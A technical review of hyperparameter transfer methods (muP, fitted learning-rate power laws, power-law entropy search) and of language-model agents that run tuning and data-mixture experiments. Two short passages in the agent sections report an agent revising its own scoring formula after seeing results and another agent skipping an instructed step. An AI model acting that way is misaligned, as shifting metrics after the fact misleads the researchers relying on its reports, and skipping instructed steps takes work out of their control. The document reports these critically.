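The spread is the standard deviation of the random starting weights. The embedding keeps the same learning rate as the width grows because it only looks up each token's list of values, which involves no sum that grows with the width. muP also changes attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another. It divides each comparison score by the number of entries in each compared vector, rather than by the square root of that number.

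At the same depth, the target's hidden layers have 256 times as many parameters as the proxy's, so tuning the proxy saves much compute. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a model the size of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. The larger model beat GPT-3's published scores, and tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining. The transferred settings were therefore good, but they may not have been the best possible at that size. Yang, Hu and colleagues also state that settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer.

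Later work suggests that most of muP's benefit comes from one row of the table, the embedding layer's learning rate. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) identified four differences between muP and a standard set-up that lowers a single learning rate as the model widens, and tested all 16 combinations. The standard set-up lowers the embedding layer's learning rate along with every other layer's, which made training unstable. Restoring only the embedding layer's rate made the standard set-up's learning rate transfer across model widths about as well as muP's.

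Kalra and Barkeshli also point out that the theory behind muP does not describe real training. It assumes a fixed amount of data and a network whose width far exceeds the number of training steps, but developers usually train larger models on more data and for many more steps than the network is wide. The evidence for muP is therefore mainly experimental, and a developer who leaves the tested range cannot rely on the theory.

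### Fitting a power law to small runs

The alternative is to measure how the best value changes with scale and extend the trend. The usual assumption is a power law:

best value = c × N^α × D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In logarithms this becomes log c + α log N + β log D, so linear regression can estimate the three unknowns from the best values at several small scales.

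Suppose a developer runs three sweeps, each over many learning rates and batch sizes. For 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, the best learning rate is 0.004. For 400 million parameters and the same tokens it is 0.002, so four times the parameters halve the rate and α = −0.5. For 100 million parameters and 32 billion tokens it is 0.008, so sixteen times the tokens double the rate and β = 0.25. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens is 100 times the first in both respects, which gives

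0.004 × 100^−0.5 × 100^0.25 = 0.0013

Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the second sweep had given a learning rate of 0.0022, an error of 10%, the prediction would have been 0.0017, or 37% too high. If the second sweep had used a 1.6-billion-parameter model, the same 10% error would have raised the prediction by only 17%. Widely spaced model sizes therefore give better predictions than many sweeps of tiny models.

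The largest published effort of this kind is the Step Law. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total. This took nearly a million GPU-hours, over three times as many as the main run of SmolLM3. The dense models they used for fitting had 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and for each combination of size and data they trained a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. The loss formed a smooth bowl with a fairly flat bottom, and its lowest points followed

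learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571

For 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch size of 1.1 million tokens. Li, Zheng and colleagues left this case out of the fit and trained a grid of 120 models to test the prediction. The predicted settings gave a loss 0.09% above the best in the grid. At a loss of 2.3, that is a difference of 0.002, well below the seed noise of 0.008 in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

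Earlier formulas came within 0.4% to 1% on the same test, but the test setup favours the Step Law. Li, Zheng and colleagues always lowered the learning rate to the same tiny final value, whereas many earlier recipes stop at a tenth of the peak. They found that the best peak rate is lower when the learning rate stops at a tenth of the peak, so a formula fitted to such runs would look wrong in their test even if it was right for the runs it was fitted to.

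Fitted laws disagree widely. Under the Step Law, the best learning rate falls by a factor of 5.2 when the number of parameters grows tenfold, and doubles when the number of training tokens grows tenfold. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) fitted a law with the batch size fixed at 4 million tokens. Under that law, the rate falls by a factor of only 1.7 with ten times the parameters, and it also falls, by a factor of 2.2, with ten times the tokens.

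Differences in how batch size is treated explain only part of this disagreement. If the batch size grows as D^0.571 and the learning rate grows as the square root of the batch size, the learning rate gains a factor of about D^0.29. That would roughly cancel the fall that Zhou, Xing and colleagues measured, leaving the rate almost constant rather than doubling it with every tenfold increase in data. The rest of the disagreement must come from other differences, such as the learning-rate schedule or the type of model, so a formula from one laboratory is a poor guide for another with a different training setup.

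Developers were still fitting their own laws for setting the learning rate in late 2026. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes sweeps with models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters, trained on 100 to 600 billion tokens. The fitted law changed considerably depending on the text used to measure the loss and the form of the equation. For a batch of 33 million tokens, it gave a learning rate of 0.00051, while the formula in another model's report gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for a different schedule.

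Estimates for the batch size vary even more. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) lists published exponents from 0.33 to 0.82, so a hundredfold increase in tokens could require a batch anywhere from 4.5 to 44 times larger. The batch size matters less if the developer retunes the learning rate for it. In the HyperP sweeps, the best loss varied by only 0.001 across batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and by 0.004 across batches of up to 2 million.

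A grid search needs many runs partly because it uses only the runs with the lowest loss to find the trend. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) replaces the single data term in the loss formula with separate terms for the number of steps and the batch size. Runs with a poor batch size then also help to fit the curve, so the method finds the trend in the best batch size from far fewer runs.

### Power-law entropy search

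Repeating a million GPU-hours of tuning for every new architecture is impractical. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (Chen, Ament and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly from Meta, uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the runs instead. Power-law entropy search (PLES) chooses runs to estimate the scaling-law coefficients c, α and β, rather than to find the best setting as ordinary Bayesian optimisation does. It may therefore test a learning rate that is probably poor if the result would help to locate the minimum.

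PLES first fits a Gaussian process to the losses of all runs so far, with model size, token count and learning rate as inputs. It then draws many random functions from the process, each a plausible relationship between these inputs and the loss. For a given model size and token count, it finds the learning rate with the lowest loss in each function. If three functions reach their minima at 0.0035, 0.0040 and 0.0046, the estimate is 0.0040 with an uncertainty of about 14%.

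Next, PLES fits the power law to these estimates by Bayesian linear regression on the logarithms, which gives an uncertainty for each coefficient as well as a value. With w = (log c, α, β), the uncertainty is

Σ = (Σ₀⁻¹ + Xᵀ Λ⁻¹ X)⁻¹

Each row of X holds 1, log N and log D for one scale. Λ holds the variances of the estimated optima, and Σ₀ is the uncertainty before any data are included. More uncertain estimates get less weight, so one with an uncertainty of 40% counts about an eighth as much as one with 14%.

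To choose the next run, PLES considers many candidates. For each, it draws a pretend result from the Gaussian process, adds it to the data and repeats the regression. The candidate's score is

(log det Σ before − log det Σ after) / (N × D)^d

The quantity log det Σ measures the overall uncertainty about the three coefficients, and N × D stands for compute. The exponent d sets how strongly PLES favours small runs. The developer has to choose it, as with a similar exponent in Yen and colleagues' method.

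The regression also gives an uncertainty for the predicted learning rate at the target size. Tuning can stop once this uncertainty is small enough that more runs would add little.

#### Three tests

The first test used an artificial loss function with known power laws for the learning rate and batch size. The second used a Gaussian process fitted to the Step Law runs as a simulator, with a target of 1 billion parameters. For the third, Chen, Ament and colleagues trained real models based on the Llama 3 design, with 9.4 million to 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

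The experiments compared PLES with three other methods at equal compute and repeated every search ten times. The first, grid search, trained about the same number of models at each size. The second ran separate Bayesian optimisation at each size, so results at one size did not guide the search at another. The third spread its runs evenly over all sizes and settings, then used the same Gaussian process and regression as PLES. This last comparison is the most informative because the two methods differ only in how they choose runs.

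In all three tests, PLES predicted the best learning rate at the target size more accurately than the other methods. It reached the lowest attainable loss there with less than a tenth of the compute they needed. Most of its runs used under 6% of the compute needed for one run at the target size. In the simulator, PLES also found the correct law for batch size, even though it chose its runs only to learn about the learning rate.

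This is a more than tenfold search speedup, but the test conditions were favourable. The artificial function follows a power law by design, and the simulator was built from data that fit one well. If the real trend departs from a power law, PLES can assign high confidence to the wrong trend, as Chen, Ament and colleagues acknowledge. The real runs were also small. If each batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, as the description suggests, the smallest models trained for only about 48 steps. The best learning rate for so short a run may be a poor guide to the best one for a run of hundreds of thousands of steps.

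The tests also did not include muP, which can require a sweep at only one model size. PLES is clearly a better way to fit a power law than a grid, but whether a developer should fit one at all depends on how reliable these laws and muP are on large models.

### Where muP transfers and where it fails

The evidence for muP is strongest when only the width changes. Changes in depth are harder to handle because each layer adds its output to a running total, so the effects of a training step accumulate across layers. In the HyperP experiments without a correction for depth, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 with 8 layers to 0.008 with 24. Depth-muP, an extension, scales down each layer's contribution and also reduces the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth. With it, the best base rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016.

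*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found a similar problem in image models. A learning rate tuned on a 12-layer network worked well for wider networks of the same depth, but a much deeper network learned poorly with it. The deeper network also trained on a different set of images, so depth may not be the only cause.

Standard muP has no rule for the amount of data. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) describes muP and the Step Law as complementary because muP covers the effect of width and the Step Law adds the effect of data.

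The sharpest disagreement is over mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) still called extending muP to these models an open challenge. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues at the Korean companies Kakao and Upstage then made a model eight times wider, adding experts in proportion, as it grew from 0.6 billion to 30.7 billion parameters. The best learning rate stayed the same with muP but shifted without it.

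Zhou, Xing and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about muP. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They trained two versions of each, one with a learning rate from their fitted law and the other with a learning rate from muP with added rules for depth, weight decay and run length. The fitted law gave better benchmark scores throughout training at both sizes. After a final stage on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the fitted law scored 43.5 on the academic benchmark MMLU, compared with 42.2 for the muP version, and 42.8 compared with 40.6 on a Chinese counterpart.

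These results can both be right, because the studies tested different things. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested whether the best rate stays the same within muP, while Zhou, Xing and colleagues tested whether muP gives a better model than a standard set-up with a well-chosen rate. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports an extreme example from outside language: the best rate drifted less than half as much with muP, but the standard set-up reached a much lower loss at every size. Kalra and Barkeshli accordingly measure transfer in three ways: how predictable the loss is, how much an error in the rate hurts as models grow, and whether the method reduces performance.

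Newer architectures may also have less need for muP. Zhou, Xing and colleagues looked in their standard models for the runaway growth of internal values that muP prevents, and did not find it. It appeared only when they left out QK-Norm, a step now common in language models that rescales the vectors used in attention. They also tuned separate learning rates for the embedding, the output layer, the hidden layers and the part that selects experts, and gained almost nothing. This seems to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli's result that the embedding's rate is critical. However, the two teams used different architectures, and the standard set-up in Kalra and Barkeshli's tests lowered the embedding's rate sharply as width grew, so correcting that rate could help more.

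Zhou, Xing and colleagues based each comparison on one pair of runs, and their version of muP combined several recent extensions, any of which could have caused the shortfall. Their results are good evidence against that combination, but they do not overturn the many tests in which muP worked across model widths.

### Whether power laws bend

Power laws fitted to small training runs can predict learning rates that are too low for larger ones. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this for models with 22 to 707 million parameters, trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens with a fixed batch size. Over short ranges, the best learning rates followed a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but at larger scales they curved above the line fitted to the small runs.

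Yang, Zhang and colleagues explain this through weight decay. Modern networks rescale their internal values, so for most weight matrices only the direction of the weights matters, not their length. A step therefore matters only through how far it turns the weights, which they call the effective learning rate. A step of a given size turns long weights less than short ones. During training, updates lengthen the weights and weight decay shortens them, until the two effects balance.

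The effective rate is proportional to the learning rate until the weights reach this balance, and to the square root of the learning rate afterwards. A longer run that needs half the effective rate must therefore use a quarter of the learning rate if its weights reach the balance, but half if they don't. Longer runs have lower best learning rates, and at lower rates the weights take longer to reach the balance. At a learning rate of 0.000015 and weight decay of 0.1, the time scale for reaching it is about 328,000 steps, longer than any of these runs. So as runs get longer, the best learning rate falls more slowly than the early trend suggests.

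The effective rate followed a straight line much more closely. The table shows how much this helped in predicting the best rate for the 707-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Yang, Zhang and colleagues fitted the trend to shorter runs of the same model, then estimated the extra training compute needed to make up for the prediction error.

| Compute for the fit, as a share of a full sweep | Extra compute, ordinary rate | Extra compute, effective rate |
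| --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

They recommend extrapolating from shorter runs of the full-size model rather than from smaller models. In this example, extrapolating from smaller models with 21% of the compute gave 2.2% extra compute for the effective rate and 7.9% for the ordinary rate, so the advantage appeared only with the effective rate. Following the recommendation would also take too much compute for a laboratory's largest model. If a full sweep tests ten learning rates, 13% of its compute equals 1.3 complete training runs.

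Kim, Lee and colleagues set the learning rate for a large model by using muP to transfer it across widths and a power law to extend it to longer runs. Their target model had 155 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. They trained five copies of a quarter-width proxy on about 500 billion tokens, estimated the best learning rate at many points during training, and extrapolated the trend to 10 trillion tokens, which gave 0.000385. They gave the proxy the same depth as the target because transfer across depth is unreliable. The five proxy runs together used about 1% as much compute as the final run.

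The final run was stable and the model performed well for its compute, but this does not show that 0.000385 was the best learning rate. A rate that is too low also produces a smooth loss curve. The fit used points between 255 and 502 billion tokens, a factor of two, and extended them by a factor of 20. A 5% error in the ratio between the best rates at the two ends of the fitted range would therefore become an error of about 23% in the predicted rate. The prediction would be too low if the trend curves upward, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues found with a different optimizer, but it is not known whether it does so here. Kim, Lee and colleagues say that a full-size sweep to check the rate was not feasible.

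### What a badly set rate costs

The loss changes little near the best learning rate, so small errors in the rate do almost no harm. In the HyperP sweeps, the estimates from a curve fitted to only three learning rates were off by 4% to 8% for the best rate but by no more than 0.14% for the lowest loss. With five rates, the largest error in the loss was about 0.001. Larger errors in the rate do more harm, and Kalra and Barkeshli note that the loss rises gradually when the rate is too low but sharply when it is too high, because training becomes unstable. A developer who is unsure should therefore choose a slightly lower rate.

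A small difference in loss can represent a lot of compute. In the top row of the table above, the predicted learning rate raised the loss by only 0.0066, but making up for it would have taken 17% more training. That difference is about the size of the seed noise in some set-ups, so a laboratory comparing two runs could waste that much training without noticing.

The HyperP study shows the effect on larger models. Its optimizer, MuonH, keeps every main weight matrix at a fixed length, which removes the need for weight decay and directly controls how far each step turns the weights. HyperP adds rules for scaling up: the learning rate falls as the inverse square root of the depth and as D^−0.32, where D is the number of training tokens. The study compares MuonH, with and without these rules, against a baseline of Muon, a related optimizer, combined with an extended version of muP. For each method,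 one sweep on a 208-million-parameter model found the best learning rate, which was then used to set the rates for models of up to 3.8 billion parameters.

Without the rules for scaling its settings, MuonH was briefly competitive at intermediate sizes but fell to 0.70 times the baseline's compute efficiency at the largest, meaning the baseline would have reached the same loss with 70% of the compute. With the rules, MuonH reached 1.58 times the baseline's efficiency, about 2.3 times what it achieved without them.

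The HyperP paper attributes the fall to a mismatch in the learning rate. That mismatch was probably large, though the paper calls it "modest". From the smallest model to the largest, the depth tripled and the number of tokens rose about 18-fold. By HyperP's own rules, the rate should have dropped to 23% of its original value, so a rate carried over unchanged would have been more than four times what it should have been.

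The 1.58-fold gain also needs careful interpretation, because the baseline's version of muP adjusts for width and depth but not for the length of the run. The baseline's learning rate was probably also too high on the largest model. A laboratory that already adjusts its learning rate for longer runs would probably get a smaller compute-efficiency gain from HyperP, while one that copies the rate unadjusted from a small model could gain more.

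## Language-model agents that run the experiments

In the searches described so far, a person listed the settings to tune and an algorithm tried values for them. A tuning agent is a language model that can also decide what to change. It reads the training code and a log of past runs, then proposes a change, such as a new learning rate or a rewritten layer. A program trains a model with the change for a fixed time and measures the validation loss. If the loss falls, the new code becomes the starting point for the next proposal; otherwise, the program restores the old code. The log records both outcomes, so later proposals can take them into account.

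### Autoresearch

The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It is a stripped-down version of nanochat, his code for training small language models. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, describes the only three files that matter. One is fixed, one contains the training code, which the agent edits, and one contains the agent's instructions, which a human writes.

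Every trial trains for exactly five minutes on one GPU, which allows about 12 trials an hour and 100 overnight. The fixed time limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model learns more from each token, for instance, but processes fewer tokens in five minutes. The best recipe therefore depends on the hardware, and it may not suit longer runs. For example, under the HyperP rule, a run on a thousand times as many tokens needs about one-ninth the learning rate.

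Astralor reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made training 11% faster, a compute-efficiency gain of about 1.1x. The other 97% of the experiments contributed nothing. According to VibeCodeHQ, the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and all the changes also helped a 24-layer one. Both accounts are secondhand. If the transfer result is right, it suggests the improvements were real, because changes that passed a single-seed check only by luck would be unlikely to help a larger model too.

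### Knowledge without a surrogate

A classical optimiser can search only the settings it has been given, so it cannot fix a badly designed layer in the training code by tuning the learning rate. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) points out that an agent can change the search space itself, because it can edit any part of the code. An agent also has background knowledge from its own training, so it can start with a learning rate that is typical for the size of the model instead of a random one.

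However, a language model has no surrogate model to calculate how uncertain each prediction is, so its search may not be systematic. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models depend on what they already know. They renamed the inputs of standard test functions and moved the best point, because Claude Opus 4.8 had solved some of the original functions on its first attempt. On the altered functions, methods that rely on the language model for proposals did much worse than Ax, Meta's Bayesian-optimisation library, and sometimes worse than random sampling.

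Brunzema and colleagues' agent, Sara, uses a Gaussian process as a tool. It can request predictions, narrow the range of a setting, switch acquisition functions, or reject a proposal and test something else. Sara did about as well as Ax on the disguised functions. On a benchmark of neural-network tuning, the agent also received a description of the task. This background knowledge helped it start well, but it finished about level with Ax.

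The agent's behaviour also depended on its instructions. In early tests, it sometimes accepted every proposal from the Gaussian process, which reduced the system to ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The final prompt includes an instruction to interpret each result before the next trial, but the agent still sometimes runs trials in batches without doing so.

### Nine methods on one task

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, used autoresearch to compare agents with classical optimisers. A program extracted 14 settings from the training code, including the depth, two batch sizes and four learning rates, and the researchers chose the range for each setting. They ran each of nine methods with three seeds and gave every search 24 hours of training time on one GPU, enough for 288 full five-minute runs.

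Four of the nine methods were classical: TPE, SMAC, CMA-ES and random search. Another four relied on a language model. Two of these were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model in place of the surrogate. The other two were agents, one that chose values for the 14 settings and one that could rewrite the training code. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. Most tests used Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and some used Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average best score in bits per byte, from a starting score of 0.991, and the share of trials that ran out of memory.

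| Method | Score | Standard deviation across seeds | Out of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code editing, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editing, Qwen | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, version closest to the original | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
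| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| 14 settings, Qwen | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

When Opus 4.6 edited the code, it tied with TPE, since the gap of 0.0002 is far smaller than the variation between seeds. When Qwen edited the code, it did clearly worse than classical methods, which found a recipe as good as Qwen's about four times faster.

#### Memory failures and memory of past trials

A training run crashes if the model and its intermediate values do not fit in the GPU's memory, which Ferreira and colleagues limited to 80 gigabytes. Crashes are common in this search space because doubling a model's depth in nanochat also doubles its width, which gives the main layers about eight times as many parameters.

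A good search should learn which settings crash. TPE and CMA-ES did, but LLAMBO's trials ran out of memory about as often as those of random search, although its prompt included every earlier trial. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that small and mid-sized language models have trouble keeping track of a search. The trials of the agent that chose values for the 14 settings hardly ever ran out of memory, but the agent made tiny changes and ended close to its starting score.

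Ferreira and colleagues also argue that avoiding crashes matters more than trying diverse settings, but their results do not fully support this. SMAC crashed more than twice as often as CMA-ES and still scored slightly better, while the method with the fewest crashes had the worst score. Crashes also used little of the budget, because a failed run stopped within 30 seconds. Random search completed about 250 successful runs and TPE about 280. Frequent crashes are therefore better seen as a sign that a method is not learning than as the main reason for its poor score.

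#### How Centaur combines the two

In Centaur, CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of trials the language model can replace the proposed settings with its own. The model receives the proposal, the centre and shape of the normal distribution CMA-ES drew it from, the five best settings and the last 20 trials. CMA-ES uses the result to update the distribution whether or not the model replaced the proposal.

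In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 133,143 tokens and had every layer attend to the full text. The language model changed the batch size to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware better, and chose layers that attend only to nearby text, which use less memory. It also raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The run scored better than any before it in the search. CMA-ES has no information about hardware or attention, so it would have had to find these effects by trial and error.

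Centaur performed worse when the language model chose too many of the trials. With Qwen choosing 80% of them, the score was 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone. With a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen choosing only 10%, the score was 0.9744, though from only two seeds. That nearly matches the 0.9739 from Opus 4.6 at the standard 30%, so changing the language model's share of trials made about as much difference as using a far stronger model.

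The team has since added more seeds and newer models. With eight seeds each, TPE averaged 0.9755 and Centaur with Opus 4.6 averaged 0.9738, reducing Centaur's lead from 0.0029 to 0.0017. The p-value for this difference is 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and this was the best of nine comparisons with TPE. Centaur with the newer Opus 4.7 scored 0.9764, slightly worse than TPE. But Opus 4.7 scored 0.9752 when it chose values for the 14 settings without a classical optimiser, so an agent alone now matches TPE even inside a fixed search space.

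### Short searches and newer models

Background knowledge should help most when there are few trials. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) had to tune many separate training set-ups for *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, so they built LLMTuna, an optimiser for searches of at most 30 trials. For each trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a description of every setting, a summary of the training code and all earlier results, then returns a value for each setting, but it cannot edit the code. The search ends early if five proposals in a row fail to improve the score by more than 0.001.

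Stern and colleagues compared LLMTuna with TPE on one set-up. LLMTuna reached 0.9780 bits per byte at its tenth trial, while TPE reached 0.9808 at its twenty-second and did not improve in the remaining eight. This is more than a twofold search speedup, but one set-up is too few for a reliable estimate. The result is compatible with TPE's strong performance in the longer searches of Ferreira and colleagues, because Optuna's version of TPE starts with ten random trials by default. Those trials take up a third of a 30-trial search but only about 3% of a 300-trial one.

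Newer models have also run much longer searches. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect tested agents on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun contest in which the aim is to reach a target loss in the fewest training steps. Contestants may change the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some hyperparameters. Two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using around 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990.

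By August the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps, so agents were behind again. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test, in which 18 models ran 153 searches starting from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 led with 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between that recipe and the human record. Claude Opus 5 came second with 2,920. But Fable's best search lasted 8.7 days and Opus 5's lasted 2.9. After 24 hours they were at 3,010 and 3,045, so much of Fable's lead came later in a longer search.

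### Improving a human-built data mixture

Data mixtures are a harder test for an agent because each trial takes longer. In August 2026, Hugging Face reported an experiment in which Claude Opus 5 designed the mixture for a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Each trial took about 38 hours on eight H100 chips, and the total budget was 11,000 GPU-hours.

A scheduler started a new agent session each time a training job finished or failed, and the agent was inactive while jobs ran. In each session, the agent read the logbook kept in earlier sessions and a file of all results, studied the new scores, wrote down its findings and submitted the next recipe. It could filter examples, repeat them, divide training into stages with different mixtures, import outside datasets, and have another model write new questions and answers.

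Over 64 sessions, the agent completed 19 training runs, and another seven failed. Its best data mixture averaged 62.8% on ten benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for a human-built mixture, the best that Hugging Face had found after more than 200,000 GPU-hours of work. The agent's mixture scored higher on all ten benchmarks.

#### What the agent inherited

The agent started with the results of those 200,000 hours. Five researchers had spent months building its main data pool, FineVision, which holds 24 million examples from 185 sources. The pool came with ratings of how relevant each answer is and how much the answer depends on the image. The agent's top-ranked recipe kept the two thirds of each image source whose text best matched the image. Hugging Face also supplied working training code and tools for removing test images.

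Much of the human work went into building the pool and comparing it with other datasets, which the agent did not have to repeat, so dividing 200,000 by 11,000 does not give a search speedup. The human-built mixture also just combined all of FineVision's sources, so larger sources had larger shares. Olmix got most of its improvement by moving away from such proportions. The agent did find a better mixture than the researchers had, but it had a much better starting point.

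#### Mistakes and a faulty grader

The agent spent several experiments responding to a fault in the grading code. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the grader accepted "B" or "B. Explanation" but rejected a "B" followed by a blank line and an explanation. The scores suggested that long answers were hurting the model, so the agent tried mixtures that ended with short answers. After three days of confusing results, it read the grading code and found the fault. Run 5 had scored 64.6% on ScienceQA with the old grader, below the baseline's 69.2%. With the corrected grader, run 5 scored 77.6% and the baseline scored 76.0%.

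Hugging Face also thinks the agent should have used the tool for writing new questions and answers more. The agent had calculated that eight chips would produce about 57,000 examples in a day, less than 1% of a training run. That is a good reason not to generate data for one run, but the examples could have been reused in later runs, and Hugging Face suggests that about 2 million might have made a difference. Generating that many would take 35 days on eight chips at the measured speed, so it is not clear that the agent's decision was a mistake within this budget.

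#### Why the two scores disagreed

Hugging Face let the agent decide how to combine the benchmark results. The best mixture was run 11 by the agent's score but run 5 by Hugging Face's. Hugging Face took the plain average of ten benchmarks at a single point in training. The agent first divided each result by the baseline's, counted one benchmark as two scores, and averaged the last three checkpoints (saved versions of the model).

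Dividing by the baseline favours gains on difficult benchmarks. A rise from 30% to 33% counts as a 10% improvement, while a rise from 75% to 78% counts as 4%. Averaging checkpoints reduces the effect of luck. The agent found that ScienceQA results varied between checkpoints of the same run by roughly four percentage points, about five times as much as the limited number of questions would explain. This is enough to move the ten-benchmark average by 0.4 percentage points.

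Averaging checkpoints is the more reliable choice, but neither set of weights is more correct. Because of the disagreement, the experiment does not identify a single best mixture. There is still little doubt about the improvement over the human-built mixture, since the four-point gain is ten times the effect of the ScienceQA variation. The agent also changed its formula several times after seeing results, so its ranking is less trustworthy than one from a formula fixed in advance.

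### Changing the optimizer during a run

The agents above wait for one run to finish before planning the next. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent changes the training algorithm during a run. The system, OPAL, uses Claude Opus 5.5 to monitor training and rewrite the code that updates the model's parameters. For example, it can lower the learning rate for one group of parameters or respond to a sudden rise in loss. The method is for researchers who can afford only one serious run and have no recipe tuned for their model or data.

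Bai and colleagues trained a 162-million-parameter language model on Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz, and on English with a quarter of the usual batch size. OPAL matched or beat the best of five recipes from the nanoGPT speedrun in each case. But those recipes were tuned for English text at the standard batch size, so they may have been poor choices for the new conditions.

A test on Amharic shows how OPAL compares with ordinary tuning. The score is in bits per sentence, and lower is better.

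| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Standard recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 |
| Standard recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from that tuned recipe | 80.73 |

Tuning only the learning rate gave a slightly better result than running OPAL from the standard recipe. But a learning-rate sweep needs several training runs, while OPAL achieved over 90% of the same improvement in one. When OPAL started from the tuned recipe, it gained only another 0.16. OPAL is therefore most useful as a replacement for a sweep, and adds little for a laboratory that has already done one.

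OPAL also improved two image generators over their official recipes. On one, it reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images from 2.18 to 1.83. Bai and colleagues note that research on image generators usually does not tune these settings carefully, so the comparison may overstate OPAL's advantage.

### Architecture or settings?

An agent that can edit code might gain more from new architectures than from better hyperparameters. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) examined 10,469 experiments by two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 27 days, the agents designed systems for detecting collisions in dashcam videos. They chose from six pretrained networks to process the images and five ways to combine the frames, and they also chose settings such as the learning rate. Li found that the choice of architecture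 explained 94% of the variance in scores.

That figure depends heavily on which architectures the agents tried. The 50 best runs with V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, averaged 0.896, while the 50 best with one of the image-only networks averaged 0.556. If half of all runs scored near each figure and the settings moved scores by 0.02 either way, architecture would explain about 99% of the variance. Removing the weak network would sharply reduce that share without changing the best system or how much tuning improves it.

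When Li used ten runs from each architecture, the figure fell from 94% to 50%. Among the runs with V-JEPA 2, how the frames were combined explained only 3.5%. So most of the effect comes from one early decision to use a network trained on video. It was a good decision, but a person could have made it by testing all six networks.

The comparison with random search is also uneven. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached 0.985 and random search 0.965. But Li started counting the agents' experiments only after people had fixed several bugs. By then the agents had results from more than 7,000 earlier experiments, while random search started with none. Both scores also exceed 0.9245, which Li gives as the project's best result, so they must come from a different measurement.

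Agents that propose settings without checking the code that applies them can also miss bugs in that code. For much of the project, the training program ignored the agents' choices of loss function and frame-pooling method. A third bug made it evaluate 8,730 experiments on contaminated data. As people fixed four bugs, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245.

Less evidence shows that freedom to change the architecture helps with language models. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, Opus 4.6 could rewrite any part of the training code but did no better than TPE tuning 14 settings. Those settings included depth and width, so TPE was also choosing part of the architecture. Agents made clear progress in the nanoGPT speedrun, but the rules let them change only the optimizer and related settings.

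### Overfitting to the validation score

Agents' best scores are partly luck, as in any search that keeps the best result. If 300 recipes were equally good and seed noise were 0.001 bits per byte, the best would look almost 0.003 better than the average, a gap as large as Centaur's original lead over TPE. Luck inflates the scores of all methods with a similar number of trials, so it may not change their ranking, but it exaggerates the improvement over the starting recipe.

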